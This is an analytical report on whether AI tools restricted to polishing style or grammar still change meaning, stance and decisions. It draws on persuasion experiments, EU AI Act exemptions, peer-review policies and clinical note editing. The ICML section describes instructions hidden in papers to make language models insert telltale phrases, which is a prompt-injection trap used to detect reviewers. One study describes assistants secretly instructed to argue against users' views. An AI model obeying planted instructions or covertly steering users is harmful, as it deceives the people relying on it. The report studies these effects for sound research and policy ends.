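The researchers classified 28 of the 55 as light users, who said the AI had generated less than 40% of their text and whose chat records confirmed this. They mostly used it to look up information or get advice on their writing, and 12 people refused to let it generate any of their essay. The light users' essays were similar in content to those of the group without AI, and the two groups felt their essays were similarly creative and personal.

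The heavy users' essays formed a tight cluster of their own. An AI judge found that the share taking no side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. These writers said their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. An official may therefore be satisfied with a polished draft and still feel that it doesn't sound like them, and a supervisor who asks only about satisfaction won't learn this.

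The comparison has a weakness because the researchers randomly decided who had access to the AI, but the participants decided how much to use it. People with a firm opinion about money may have wanted to write the essay themselves, while those with no particular view let the AI do it. In that case, some of the heavy users' essays would have been neutral even without the AI, and the light users' essays might have resembled the control group's whatever the AI did.

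The heavy users became more neutral, while the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues came across as more extreme. This is probably because a model asked whether money leads to happiness tends to give both sides, but a model given the writer's position will write in support of it. An agency therefore can't assume that AI editing will always make recommendations bolder or always blander. The effect depends partly on how clearly the official has already taken a position.

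The light users also took information and advice from the AI but chose the words themselves, which is nearly the opposite of what a style-only rule permits. If the aim is a text that reflects its author, their approach looks at least as good as following that rule. But an essay can resemble other people's and still rest on facts that an AI selected. A tribunal that wants its members to reach decisions without AI has good reason to worry more about that than about their prose.

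### Suggestions that arrive in mid-sentence

Approving AI text might also change the approver's mind. In the best-known study of this, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early language model, that suggested continuations whenever they paused. Without telling the writers, the researchers had set it to generate arguments either that social media was good or that it was bad.

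Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as those without one to argue its side in a given sentence, although they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any of its words. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Few writers noticed the slant; 10% of those who shared the assistant's opinion said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed with it.

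More recent experiments had the same result with other topics. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes research, reported in March 2026, in which more than 2,500 people wrote about questions such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Those with a biased assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale. Views shifted even among people who accepted none of its suggestions, and a disclaimer didn't prevent the shift.

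*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) helps to show how reading a suggestion could have this effect. In the study, 19 people watched replays of their own writing sessions and explained what they had been thinking. Many had barely started to form a thought when the suggestion appeared, and they switched to judging whether they agreed with it. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one said. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". They still felt in control because they could always delete the text later.

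Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the sessions from 2023. Writers were much more likely to write about a topic if the assistant had mentioned it, even in passages they composed themselves.

The official approved "The panel will normally consider late applications" because "it wasn't wrong", which is a low standard. However, in all these experiments the AI intervened before the writers had finished deciding what to say. A polishing tool is used afterwards, when the official should already have a view. Mor Naaman, who worked on the experiments, told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the seed of the idea is his.

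This supports the argument that the order of events protects the decision, but the protection depends on the software as well as the rule. If an agency allows AI for "grammar and style" and officials use a word processor that also completes their sentences, the AI may suggest "will consider late applications" as soon as someone has typed "The panel". An agency that relies on the order of events should switch that feature off. It also shouldn't assume that an official's view is final once a draft exists, because people often work out what they think by revising. The autocomplete experiments can't show whether approving polished text shifts the writer's own opinion.

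### How far a hidden slant can move people

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment that recruited 3,160 American voters to use a general-purpose assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

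The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. This was about a 1 percentage point change in support for a payment of $1,500 a month, with a margin of error that included zero. The one open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert effect was small partly because the assistant had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people in the group never saw it mention the subject. An AI editor isn't limited in this way, since it handles every recommendation that officials put through it. But lack of exposure doesn't fully explain the small effect. Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations even among people whom the assistant did reach, and those who gave it more openings were no more persuaded than the rest. The assistant typically wrote 54 words about basic income per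 conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The four-word phrase "remains free to consider" may have more than the very small effect this evidence suggests. The assistants in the autocomplete experiments also didn't announce that they were trying to persuade anyone, yet they moved people by almost half a point on a five-point scale. The open conversation about basic income moved people about as much (0.49 points), though the topics and participants differed, so the match may be a coincidence. People in the autocomplete experiments were working on the very question the AI was slanting, while Velez's participants came across an aside about basic income while doing something else. A director who reads a recommendation on late applications is, like the people in the autocomplete experiments, attending to the question at hand.

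People partly noticed the covert argument. They rated the assistant slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it. Bias in a tool that only adjusts wording would probably be harder to notice, because the tool never raises a subject that the user didn't.

### Claims persuade more than wording

Research on why AI is persuasive gives the style-only rule some support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned chatbots different instructions for persuading people, then compared the number of claims the chatbots made under each instruction with how far people's attitudes moved. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports later experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. The number of fact-checkable claims seemed to account for much of the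 AI's advantage, and it also helped explain why some humans were more persuasive than others.

An AI that follows a style-only rule can't add claims. If claims persuade readers more than style does, the rule removes the AI's strongest means of persuasion and leaves it with tone, order and emphasis. That would fit the results of Röttger and colleagues, where the largest shift by far was in how informative the text seemed, and distortion was greatest when the model had to invent most of the content.

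It also shows that a supervisor should look first for edits that add a reason, such as "because most late files are complete". These are likely to influence the director more than edits that make an existing reason sound warmer, and they are easier to spot. But these studies were about conversations in which an AI could keep producing new arguments, and a two-page recommendation contains only a few. When the claims are fixed and the case is close, the director may have little besides the official's wording to base a decision on.

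### When the reader is also an AI

Some organisations now use AI to read and score documents, and a model may respond to polishing differently from a person. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the peer review of scientific papers with AI reviewers. A model rewrote human-written papers paragraph by paragraph while preserving content such as the reported results. The papers' average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10 after the model had polished 40% of the text. The simulation accepted papers that scored at least 6, so an increase of that size could turn a narrow rejection into an acceptance.

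Li and colleagues call this a descriptive check. A model that rewrites a technical paragraph can change more than its style, and the higher scores might also reflect better writing. In another part of the study, however, people with graduate training in computer science judged 15 pairs of papers, each with one by a human and one by an AI, for which the AI reviewers had most strongly favoured the AI's paper. They chose the human's paper 56.7% of the time and the AI's 33.3%. These were whole papers rather than polished versions of the same one, but the result suggests that AI reviewers favour something in AI prose that experts value less.

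At the funding agency, this could affect applicants more than officials. Suppose the agency lets applicants use AI to polish their proposals and has another AI give each proposal a first score. A polished proposal might then pass a cut-off that an equally good unpolished one missed, even though the polishing changed no facts. No official would have approved the wording that made the difference, and a director who saw only the proposals above the cut-off couldn't tell that wording had affected the result. The agency could test for this before the round opens by scoring a sample of old proposals twice, once as submitted and once after polishing.

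## Rules now in force that depend on the boundary

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, contains two provisions that work like style-only rules. One exempts some editing tools from the Act's strictest requirements, and the other lets them return text without marking it as AI-generated. The boundary differs between the two, so the same edit can count as stylistic under one but not the other.

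### The exemption for finished human work

The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for recruitment, promotion, school admissions and decisions about essential public benefits. Before selling such a system, its developer (called the provider) has to manage its risks, document how it works and declare that it conforms to the law. Under Article 6(3), a provider can avoid these requirements if the system meets any of four conditions, one of which is that it is "intended to improve the result of a previously completed human activity".

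According to recital 53 of the Act (2024), one of its introductory notes, the condition would apply to AI that improves the language of documents people have already drafted, for instance by giving them a professional tone or an academic style, or by matching them to a brand's messaging. Such a system poses less risk, according to the recital, because it only adds a layer to something a human has done. The Canadian tribunals rely on the same argument from the order of events.

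The funding agency's tool probably wouldn't need the exemption, because ordinary grants aren't among the listed uses. A benefits office that used the same tool to tidy officials' assessments of claimants might well need it.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the exemption in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). A human must have completed an activity that led to a result, and the AI must improve that result, for example by making it clearer without changing the conclusion. The AI may verify or refine the work but not replace it or provide a materially different result. The improvement also shouldn't change the "rights, protection, legal or economic position" of anyone affected by the text or by decisions based on it.

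Changing "may consider late applications" to "will consider" would fail this test because it gives applicants something they didn't have. Changing it to "remains free to consider" is harder to classify. That edit doesn't change anyone's legal position, but if its warmer tone leads a director to fund someone, a decision based on the text has changed that person's economic position. Read strictly, the test would exclude any edit that sways a reader, and a provider can't know in advance which edits will.

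Other parts of the guidelines make a strict reading less likely. The conditions depend on what a system is *intended* to do, and a provider that meets one of them doesn't have to assess separately whether the system poses a significant risk, though the Commission accepts that some risks might remain. In effect, the Act presumes that a tool for improving finished text won't materially influence the decision. Every style-only rule depends on this assumption that the restriction is sufficient. But the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly and in light of the general requirement that a system not materially influence outcomes. That should stop a provider from calling a tool an "improver" when it plainly rewrites conclusions, but it gives little guidance on tone.

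*Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (Data Protection Report, 2026) describes two employment examples that show where the Commission would set the boundary. An AI that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications can be exempt under the condition for narrow procedural tasks. If the AI works out the necessary qualifications from a general description of the job, that condition no longer applies. This division is sensible because whoever chooses the qualifications decides who can apply.

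The other example that can be exempt is an AI that refines promotion evaluations drafted by humans and flags potentially biased wording. If a manager writes that an employee "usually meets deadlines" and the tool changes this to "reliably meets deadlines", the manager's overall verdict is the same, but a promotion panel comparing two close candidates could easily prefer the second wording. In experiments by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance made writers seem more confident. In an evaluation, such a shift helps or harms the employee rather than the writer.

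According to Data Protection Report, the Commission's view is that involving a human doesn't exempt a system from the high-risk category. That seems right, given how seldom writers corrected AI text in experiments. The exemption is also unavailable if the system profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them, or if it belongs to a larger system whose combined output materially influences individual decisions. A company therefore couldn't split a tool that scores benefit claims into a scorer and a "language improver" and exempt the second part.

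### Who checks the exemption, and when it applies

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies. It has to write down the system's purpose, why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition applies and why, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. It must also register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask for the assessment, re-examine the classification and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

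A provider could complete that assessment without examining any edits, because nothing on the list requires it to measure how often the tool changes a claim, a hedge or a word such as "may". An authority that suspected a problem could measure this itself, but it would first need a reason to look at a product registered as a language improver.

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 June, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The rules for the listed high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the final approval of the change at the end of June. The timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026,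 gives the new date as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. The exemption for language improvement is therefore law, but there is no experience yet of how providers use it.

### Standard editing and the duty to mark AI text

The second exemption already applies. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated or AI-altered text in a form that software can read, and to make the text detectable as such. The duty began on 2 August 2026, and on 2 December it extended to certain systems on the market before August. It doesn't cover AI that assists with "standard editing" or that doesn't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning.

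The European Commission's (2026) final guidelines, issued in July 2026, define standard editing, which is exempt from marking, as preparing existing content for publication, for instance through small edits to readability, grammar and format. Editing that materially changes the content's "meaning, style or intent" goes beyond this, so a large enough change of style can remove the exemption even if the meaning stays the same. Examples of exempt edits include grammar correction and minor polishing. Summaries need marking, and so does rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction.

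(The definition has "or" where the example has "and", which leaves unclear how to treat a thorough rewrite that changes only the style. An AI asked to make the guidelines consistent would have to choose one of the two.)

The table compares the two exemptions for edits to a finished text. Entries with "probably" are interpretations, since the guidelines don't address those cases directly.

| Edit | Exempt from the high-risk rules? | Exempt from marking? |
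|---|---|---|
| Correcting grammar | Yes | Yes |
| Making the tone more professional | Yes | Only if the change is minor |
| Matching a brand's messaging | Yes | Probably not, if the messaging changes |
| Translating | Probably | Yes |
| Reversing the conclusion | No | No |

The exemptions differ partly because the rules serve different purposes. Marking is meant to show where a text came from, and a memo that an AI has rewritten in a new tone is largely the AI's prose, whatever its effect on a decision. But evidence suggests that tone can influence readers, so the marking rule has the better boundary for keeping AI out of decisions. Crossing that boundary only triggers a mark, though, and the high-risk rules, which would do more to protect people, exempt changes of tone.

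Many tools can both correct a comma and write a whole memo. The Commission says the marking duty doesn't apply to content the system altered only in a minor way. Providers who don't want to mark everything therefore need software that decides, for each output, whether an edit was minor. The four researchers in the study by Wu and colleagues disagreed with one another when they made that judgment. Marking all the output would be simpler, but readers would learn very little from a mark that appears on every spell-checked email.

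A small edit can also be important. The guidelines exempt very short outputs, such as single words, from the duty. A tool that suggests replacing "may" with "will", and returns only that word, would apparently not have to mark its output, even though the edit would change the official's policy.

The treatment of translation shows how unsettled the boundary is. In its summary of the earlier draft, the law firm Covington listed AI translations with summaries and removed objects, apparently as non-exempt alterations. The final text exempts translations. Calling translation standard editing seems odd because it replaces every word, but Chen and Chen found that translating messages into German and back preserved more of the writer's hostility than some AI polishing did. Still, if the other language uses different words for permission and doubt, a translator has to decide which one "may" expresses.

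Article 50(4) separately requires anyone who publishes AI-generated text on matters of public interest to label it, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The EU relies on human review here, although it doesn't accept human involvement as a reason to exempt a high-risk system. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models told to preserve the stance of posts shifted it anyway, and concluded that existing EU legislation may not be enough to address AI's influence on public opinion.

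### Peer review

Researchers who review papers for a machine-learning conference are in a similar position to the funding agency's official. They write assessments that a more senior person, called an area chair, uses to recommend acceptance or rejection.

ICML, one of the field's largest conferences, adopted two policies for 2026. Reviewers under the first couldn't use language models at all. Those under the second could use one to help understand a paper and polish their review, but not to suggest the paper's strengths and weaknesses, propose key points, outline the review or write it. The second policy is clearer than a rule allowing only "grammar and style" edits because it lists the parts of the job that involve judgment. It is also looser, because it lets a model explain the paper, which can influence reviewers before they have an opinion.

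The organisers enforced the first policy by hiding instructions in the papers for any language model to include particular phrases in the review. This caught roughly 500 reviewers who had used AI after agreeing not to, and ICML rejected nearly 500 papers connected with them.

The trap wouldn't have worked for separating reviewers who used AI to polish their writing from those who used it to judge the paper. The second policy allowed reviewers to give the paper to a model, so a telltale phrase in a review wouldn't prove that they had asked for a list of weaknesses. A reviewer who pasted in only their own draft for polishing would never have triggered the trap. The total ban was enforceable because any use of AI on the paper broke it.

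ICLR had a different rule. Abdulhai and colleagues, who studied the conference's reviews, describe it as forbidding AI-generated reviews. The policy ICLR published for 2026 was looser. It allowed help with grammar and clarity, required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model, and held them responsible for what they submitted. Reviewers who let an AI write the review without disclosing it broke the rule on either description.

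The estimate that AI generated 21% of the roughly 75,000 reviews came from a detection program made by the company Pangram. One passage of the paper describes this group as "generated or heavily edited", so it may include some human reviews that an AI rewrote thoroughly. The one-point gap in scores comes from the paper's abstract and should be 0.3, because the averages in the body are 4.43 for the AI-generated reviews and 4.13 for the human ones.

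The reviews also stressed different things. Human reviewers were 58% more likely to criticise a paper's clarity and 32% more likely to comment on its relevance. The AI-generated reviews were 136% more likely to mention reproducibility and 84% more likely to mention scalability. An area chair who read mostly AI-generated reviews would therefore read less about clarity and relevance.

The reviews show what can happen when people break a rule, but they don't measure the effect of permitted polishing. A reviewer enters the score as a number, separately from the text, so an AI that tidies the prose afterwards can't change it. If AI affected the scores, it was probably because reviewers had let it assess the paper. Choosing the criteria is also a decision about content.

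Pangram found that in a further 39% of reviews, AI had edited or written part of the text. Abdulhai and colleagues mention this group but don't analyse it. It is more relevant here because some of these reviewers presumably did only what the policy allowed. To learn whether polishing affected area chairs, a conference could keep reviewers' drafts and randomly assign chairs to see either the draft or the polished version.

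### A court that treats proofreading as too risky

The Canadian tribunals let members use AI to edit decisions they have written. By contrast, the Supreme Court of New South Wales told judges in guidelines issued in November 2024 not to use generative AI to edit or proofread draft judgments, and not to submit any part of a draft to such a program. Confidentiality is one obvious reason for the ban, but it also means that nobody has to decide whether an edit was stylistic.

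The court's practice note for lawyers is even more direct about wording, barring them from using generative AI to strengthen, dilute or rephrase a witness's evidence. The ban on rephrasing is important because it applies even when a sentence keeps its literal meaning. The experiment with Mrs. Smith's fire supports this approach. If a witness says "the candle toppled" and the affidavit reads "she toppled the candle", a court may assign more blame without noticing why.

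Judges and lawyers in New South Wales can still use a spelling checker because the practice note, like NCAT's fact sheet, excludes technology that merely corrects spelling or grammar from its definition of generative AI. The rule therefore depends on the tool used rather than the edits made. Since a spelling checker can't do anything else, a supervisor can check which program someone used instead of comparing drafts. That is harder now that ordinary word processors include language models, because a button labelled "grammar" may run either kind of program.

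### Publishers and Wikipedia

Academic publishers mostly care about disclosure. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and thousands of other journals, requires authors to declare their use of language models but exempts "AI assisted copy editing". The exemption covers improvements to the readability and style of human-written text, including changes of wording, but not generative editorial work or the creation of content. Authors remain accountable and must agree that the edited text reflects their original work.

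Springer Nature's definition covers correcting errors of tone as well as grammar, spelling and punctuation. But whether "suggests" should be "shows" depends on the evidence, and a model that treats caution as an error of tone will overstate the findings. In the paraphrasing tests by Belem and colleagues, hedged findings were the most likely to be strengthened. Because authors don't have to disclose the editing, peer reviewers have no particular reason to check whether it made the claims stronger. The exemption makes more sense for researchers who write in a second language, who would otherwise have to attach to every paper a declaration that native speakers could avoid.

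Wikipedia's rule is narrower. It allows only basic copyedits and bars the model from adding content of its own. The guideline also warns that a model may change a sentence so that the cited sources no longer support it.

That warning gives reviewers something to check against, because a Wikipedia editor can open the cited source. An official who wonders whether "normally" belongs in a recommendation can consult only their own intentions. Wikipedia also keeps every version of an article and lets anyone compare two of them, so a reader who notices a changed claim can find out when it changed and restore the earlier wording. Of these institutions, only Wikipedia would let someone like Duane, the law professor who found errors in the US evidence rules, catch an AI's mistake without being asked to review the text. But if an editor polishes a paragraph before first posting it, the history contains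 only the polished version, so readers have no earlier wording to compare it with.

### LinkedIn's change from rewriting to proofreading

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered members an AI feature that rewrote their posts. On 30 July 2026 it announced that it was dropping the feature. LinkedIn's product chief, Hari Srinivasan, said the replacement "proofreads your words, but does not change your voice" (Tubefilter, 2026).

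The company had reasons other than keeping AI out of people's opinions. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button*, describes the change as part of a campaign against low-quality AI content, which also included a button for reporting it. Pangram had flagged 40% of long posts on the site as entirely AI-generated. Srinivasan was concerned that posts sounded inauthentic, but said that using AI to refine one's thoughts isn't always bad.

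The change should still reduce shifts in stance, because those shifts came from requests to improve a post or make it more engaging. Chen and Chen's results suggest that even a small model changes few words when told only to correct grammar. How much LinkedIn's members benefit depends on the instructions behind the button. "Don't change the voice" resembles the request to preserve the writer's exact tone, which one model in those tests followed closely and another largely ignored. Members who want the old rewrite can also get it from any chatbot and paste it in.

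### Which way clinicians correct AI drafts

Hospitals have a rule similar to the one for tribunal members, which is that a clinician must review and sign each note. At University of California Health, two commercial AI systems listen to appointments and draft the notes. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 62,811 sections of these drafts with the versions clinicians signed. The study shows how professionals correct AI wording when they will be held responsible for it. Because the AI wrote the first drafts, the study can't show what happens when an AI edits a clinician's own text.

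On average, clinicians deleted about 3.4 sentences per section and added 2.6, whereas the writers studied by Röttger and colleagues left most AI paragraphs untouched. The clinicians had been in the room and knew what the patient said, and an error could harm someone or lead to a lawsuit. Some of their changes presumably added information that the AI could not have heard.

When clinicians reworded a sentence, they added caution more often than they removed it. The reworded passages gained a hedge they had previously lacked in 4,803 sections and lost all their hedges in 3,135. Of the 6,568 sections with relevant changes, 52% became less certain, 38% became more certain and the rest stayed equally certain. This fits the tendency of several models to overstate certainty. It also fits earlier interviews, in which clinicians told researchers that they "tend to hedge more in medicine" and that phrases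 such as "low suspicion" offer some legal protection.

The numbers are less conclusive than they look, because clinicians' replacements were longer than the passages they replaced. The rate of hedges barely changed, from about 2.9 per hundred words before editing to 3.0 after. The list of hedges, which included common words such as "or" and "if", also had 386 terms that signal uncertainty and only 46 that signal certainty, so almost any added text was more likely to count as caution. The comparisons also leave out the sentences that clinicians deleted outright, many of which may have contained hedges.

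Direct substitutions avoid the problem of length. Clinicians most often changed "likely" to "possibly" (71 times), and they changed "likely" to "possible" another 20 times. None of the ten most common substitutions changed "possible" or "possibly" to "likely". This is better evidence that these clinicians found the AI too confident, though 91 substitutions is few for a collection of this size.

The funding agency could easily keep a similar count. If officials who review the AI's edits restore "may" and "suggests" far more often than they delete them, the tool is probably overstating their views, including in some drafts where nobody noticed. Similar numbers of restorations and deletions would be less informative, because they could mean either that the tool favors neither stronger nor weaker claims or that officials aren't reading closely enough to notice a bias.

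## Tests of tighter restrictions on what an AI editor may do

Counting the AI edits that officials reverse can expose a bad tool, but only after the director has read some of its work. An agency could act earlier by limiting the AI to a list of operations, making the official approve each change, using software to compare the original and edited versions, or testing whether independent readers draw different conclusions from the two versions.

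A short example helps to show what each method would catch. Suppose the official writes:

> Last year the panel recieved 60 late applications and turned down 45. Staff reports suggests that most were late because of a fault in the online form. The panel may consider late applications which followed such a fault. It should not waive the fee for other late applicants. Some panel members fear that a second deadline would encourage lateness, but the benefits probably outweigh the drawbacks. The agency has not yet estimated the cost of the extra work.

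The official asks an AI to polish the paragraph, and it makes five changes:

| Draft | AI's version | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "recieved" | "received" | Corrects the spelling |
| "reports suggests" | "reports show" | Corrects the grammar but removes a hedge |
| "may consider" | "will consider" | Turns a permission into a commitment |
| "applications which followed" | "applications, which followed" | Implies that every late application followed a fault, so the sentence now covers them all |
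| "turned down 45" | "funded 15" | States the same fact more favourably, if the panel decided every application |

### Limiting the AI to listed operations

Researchers who build grammar-correction software have worked on this problem for years. They distinguish minimal-edit correction, which repairs only clear errors, from fluency correction, which also makes the text sound more natural. *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction* (Staruch and Graliński, 2026) illustrates the difference with a learner's sentence about solving a math problem "using vary ways". Minimal-edit correction changes the phrase to "using various ways". Fluency correction changes it to "using various methods" and also changes "in math club" to "in the math club".

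Researchers score these systems on precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's edits that human annotators also made, and recall is the share of the annotators' corrections that the system made. If a text contains ten errors and a system makes eight edits, six of them right, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Unnecessary edits, which researchers call over-correction, lower precision. The usual tests of minimal editing give precision more weight than recall, because a wrong correction is considered worse than a missed error, according to *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025).

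Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, compared broad and narrow instructions on seven models, using essays mostly by people learning English. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score when the models corrected one sentence at a time:

| Instruction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fix all grammatical and spelling errors | 57.6% | 51.1% |
| Make minimal edits and don't paraphrase | 70.2% | 30.7% |
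| Make minimal edits, with eight examples | 66.1% | 40.6% |
| The same, plus a list of 25 permitted types of correction | 66.5% | 41.3% |

The narrower instruction made the model's edits more trustworthy, but the model missed more than two-thirds of the errors. Examples recovered about half of the lost recall. The list of permitted operations, the closest thing here to a tighter style-only rule, added very little. It helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1-Pro slightly and made the other four commercial models, including GPT-5.4, slightly worse.

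Karpo and Chernodub found that models made fewer unnecessary edits when they received many sentences at once, possibly because less attention went to each. On a separate test set, Gemini 3.1-Pro's precision rose from about 53% with the plain instruction to 74% with the list, the examples and batches of 15 sentences. It reached 82% with a prompt that the researchers had refined, with another AI's help, for a smaller Gemini model. That prompt replaced the 25 categories with a plain description of what to fix and what to leave alone, and it allowed only a few kinds of punctuation change. An agency that wants a list should probably write a short one and test it on its own tool.

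An official's draft contains fewer mistakes than a learner's essay, which makes high precision harder to achieve. If a tool makes five unnecessary edits per page, they are a small share of its edits on a page with 50 errors but most of its edits on a page with two. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (Goto, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) tested three small models on English texts with few errors. Only 20% to 36% of the models' edits matched the annotators' corrections. The researchers then had each model correct every text eight times and kept only the edits that appeared in all eight versions, a rule similar to the minority veto that the US rulemakers used. This raised precision to between 38% and 42% but reduced one model's recall from 61.5% to 33.1%.

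Models also edit text that has nothing wrong with it. In *CLFEC* (2026), a test on Chinese professional writing, DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.09 edits per hundred characters in error-free passages. Running the same model as an agent reduced this to 0.39.

None of these figures measures how often edits changed the meaning. "Various methods" counts as an error if the annotators left "ways" alone, though it would mislead no reader. But an edit of a permitted type can change what a text requires. The 25 categories include determiners such as "a" and "the", and swapping "a party" and "the party" in the draft of Evidence Rule 103(a) would have changed who could appeal.

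In the example, a tool that corrected only spelling, agreement and punctuation would fix "recieved", change "suggests" to "suggest" and leave "may" and "turned down 45" alone. This is much better than the polished version. But the tool might still add the comma before "which", since many American style guides recommend either a comma there or the word "that".

### A comma worth $5 million

The First Circuit's *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017) shows how much such a comma can matter. Maine's overtime law exempted several kinds of work with food, ending with "packing for shipment or distribution". Oakhurst's delivery drivers distributed milk but didn't pack it. If "distribution" was a separate item in the list, the law didn't entitle them to overtime. If the phrase meant packing for either shipment or distribution, the exemption didn't cover them.

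A comma after "shipment" would have settled the question in the company's favour. The company said the comma was missing because Maine's drafting manual tells drafters not to put one before the last item in a series. The drivers pointed out that the manual also warns drafters to take care when an item has a modifier. They added that the words for the exempt activities all ended in "-ing", unlike "shipment" and "distribution". The company's best reply was that if "distribution" was not the last item, then "packing" was, and the list had no "or" before it.

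The judges found the text ambiguous and ruled for the drivers, because Maine law requires courts to interpret unclear wage laws in line with their protective purpose. The company later agreed to pay $5 million, according to the ABA Journal's *Dairy company settles overtime suit that hinged on lack of Oxford comma*. The Maine Legislature also rewrote the exemption in *An Act To Amend the Laws Governing Overtime*, which separates the items with semicolons and replaces "distribution" with "distributing".

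The case doesn't show a copy-editor's mistake, because nobody had edited a comma out of the law. But an AI told to correct only the punctuation could have inserted one, as many style guides advise, and the drivers would have lost their argument. An AI that followed Maine's manual could make a clear list ambiguous by deleting its last comma. A punctuation-only rule therefore needs an exception for lists and clauses that determine who qualifies for something. Someone also has to recognise those passages, which is harder than identifying punctuation.

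### Approving changes one at a time

Word processors can show each proposed edit as a tracked change, so the official doesn't have to find the edits before deciding whether to accept or reject them.

This is an advantage because people are poor at noticing altered words in ordinary reading. In *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations*, participants read short texts twice and tried to detect words that had changed. The results suggested that readers don't always take in a word's full meaning, but take in more detail when the sentence puts the word in focus. *Good enough processing*, a review of later research, describes the related claim that people read superficially unless their task requires more. An official who checks only whether a marked-up sentence reads well may never consider whether its meaning has changed.

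The most informative test of one-by-one approval comes from *Beyond the Chat* (2023), which studied an editor built on GPT-4. In one experiment, 35 people customised travel emails about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia. The AI placed its suggestions in the text, where participants could accept or dismiss each one. The researchers had told the AI to include subtle factual errors in about half of its replies.

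Participants blocked only 23.4% of the inaccurate edits. They blocked 43.5% in another task, where the editor warned them when an edit added new information and offered web searches to check it. When someone also audited the finished email, with the AI's contributions highlighted, the two stages together stopped or detected 73% of the errors.

The errors concerned unfamiliar countries, so participants often had to look something up, whereas the official can tell that "will" is wrong without searching. But the participants seem to have known that the tool was unreliable, while an official expects a proofreader to be right. The experiment therefore doesn't provide an error rate for changes of meaning, but it shows that an accept button alone doesn't make people check. The warnings were also attached to particular edits, unlike the general disclaimers that failed to change writers' behaviour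 in the study by Röttger and colleagues.

Participants in other studies of AI writing tools showed the same habit. Those in *TreeWriter* (2026) valued having changes highlighted, but many said they often accepted suggestions without close inspection, even though the software asked them to confirm. In *Semantic Commit* (2025), people who had said they were sceptical of AI changes still relied on them too much when the changes looked seamless or the tool hadn't flagged a conflict.

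Training doesn't stop reviewers from missing errors or introducing new ones either. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared translators with experts in language technology as they corrected machine translations of specialised texts. The translators corrected 194 mistranslated passages, left 131 unchanged and changed 33 without fixing them. They also introduced errors into 26 correct passages. The language-technology experts, who intervened more, left only 68 errors unchanged but introduced 33 new ones.

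Tracked changes work best when the edits are small. Ordinary comparison software matches strings of characters, so a rewritten paragraph appears as many deletions and insertions. *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026) contrasts this with software that aligns passages by meaning and can show which claims the writer added, removed or replaced. *Beyond the Chat* avoided the problem by requiring the AI to return the exact original words and their replacement for each edit. With this format, a program could discard any edit that touches a number or a protected word such as "may", whatever the AI's instructions were.

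In the example, the official sees five marks. "Will" stands out if the official stops to read it. "Show" is easier to miss because it replaces a verb that was wrong, so the official may accept the whole edit as a grammar correction. The comma is also easy to miss because it is one character long. "Funded 15" is true, so the official has no obvious reason to reject it.

### Comparing the versions automatically

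Software can look for changes that a tired reviewer misses. The simplest check counts particular words in both versions, such as "not", "must", "may", "all" and "some", along with numbers and hedges. It would flag the lost "may" in the example, and also the lost hedge if its list included "suggests".

A word count misses changes in meaning when an edit rearranges the same words. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) includes a test item about a man who didn't go to the store but went to the park. One altered version is "He went to the store, but he didn't go to the park." Both sentences contain one negation and nearly the same words, yet they contradict each other. A word count would also miss the reversed comparison in the student essay about self-driving cars. Word lists also raise false alarms. They would flag the edited sentence "The panel remains free to consider late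 applications" because "may" is gone, although the panel's power is unchanged.

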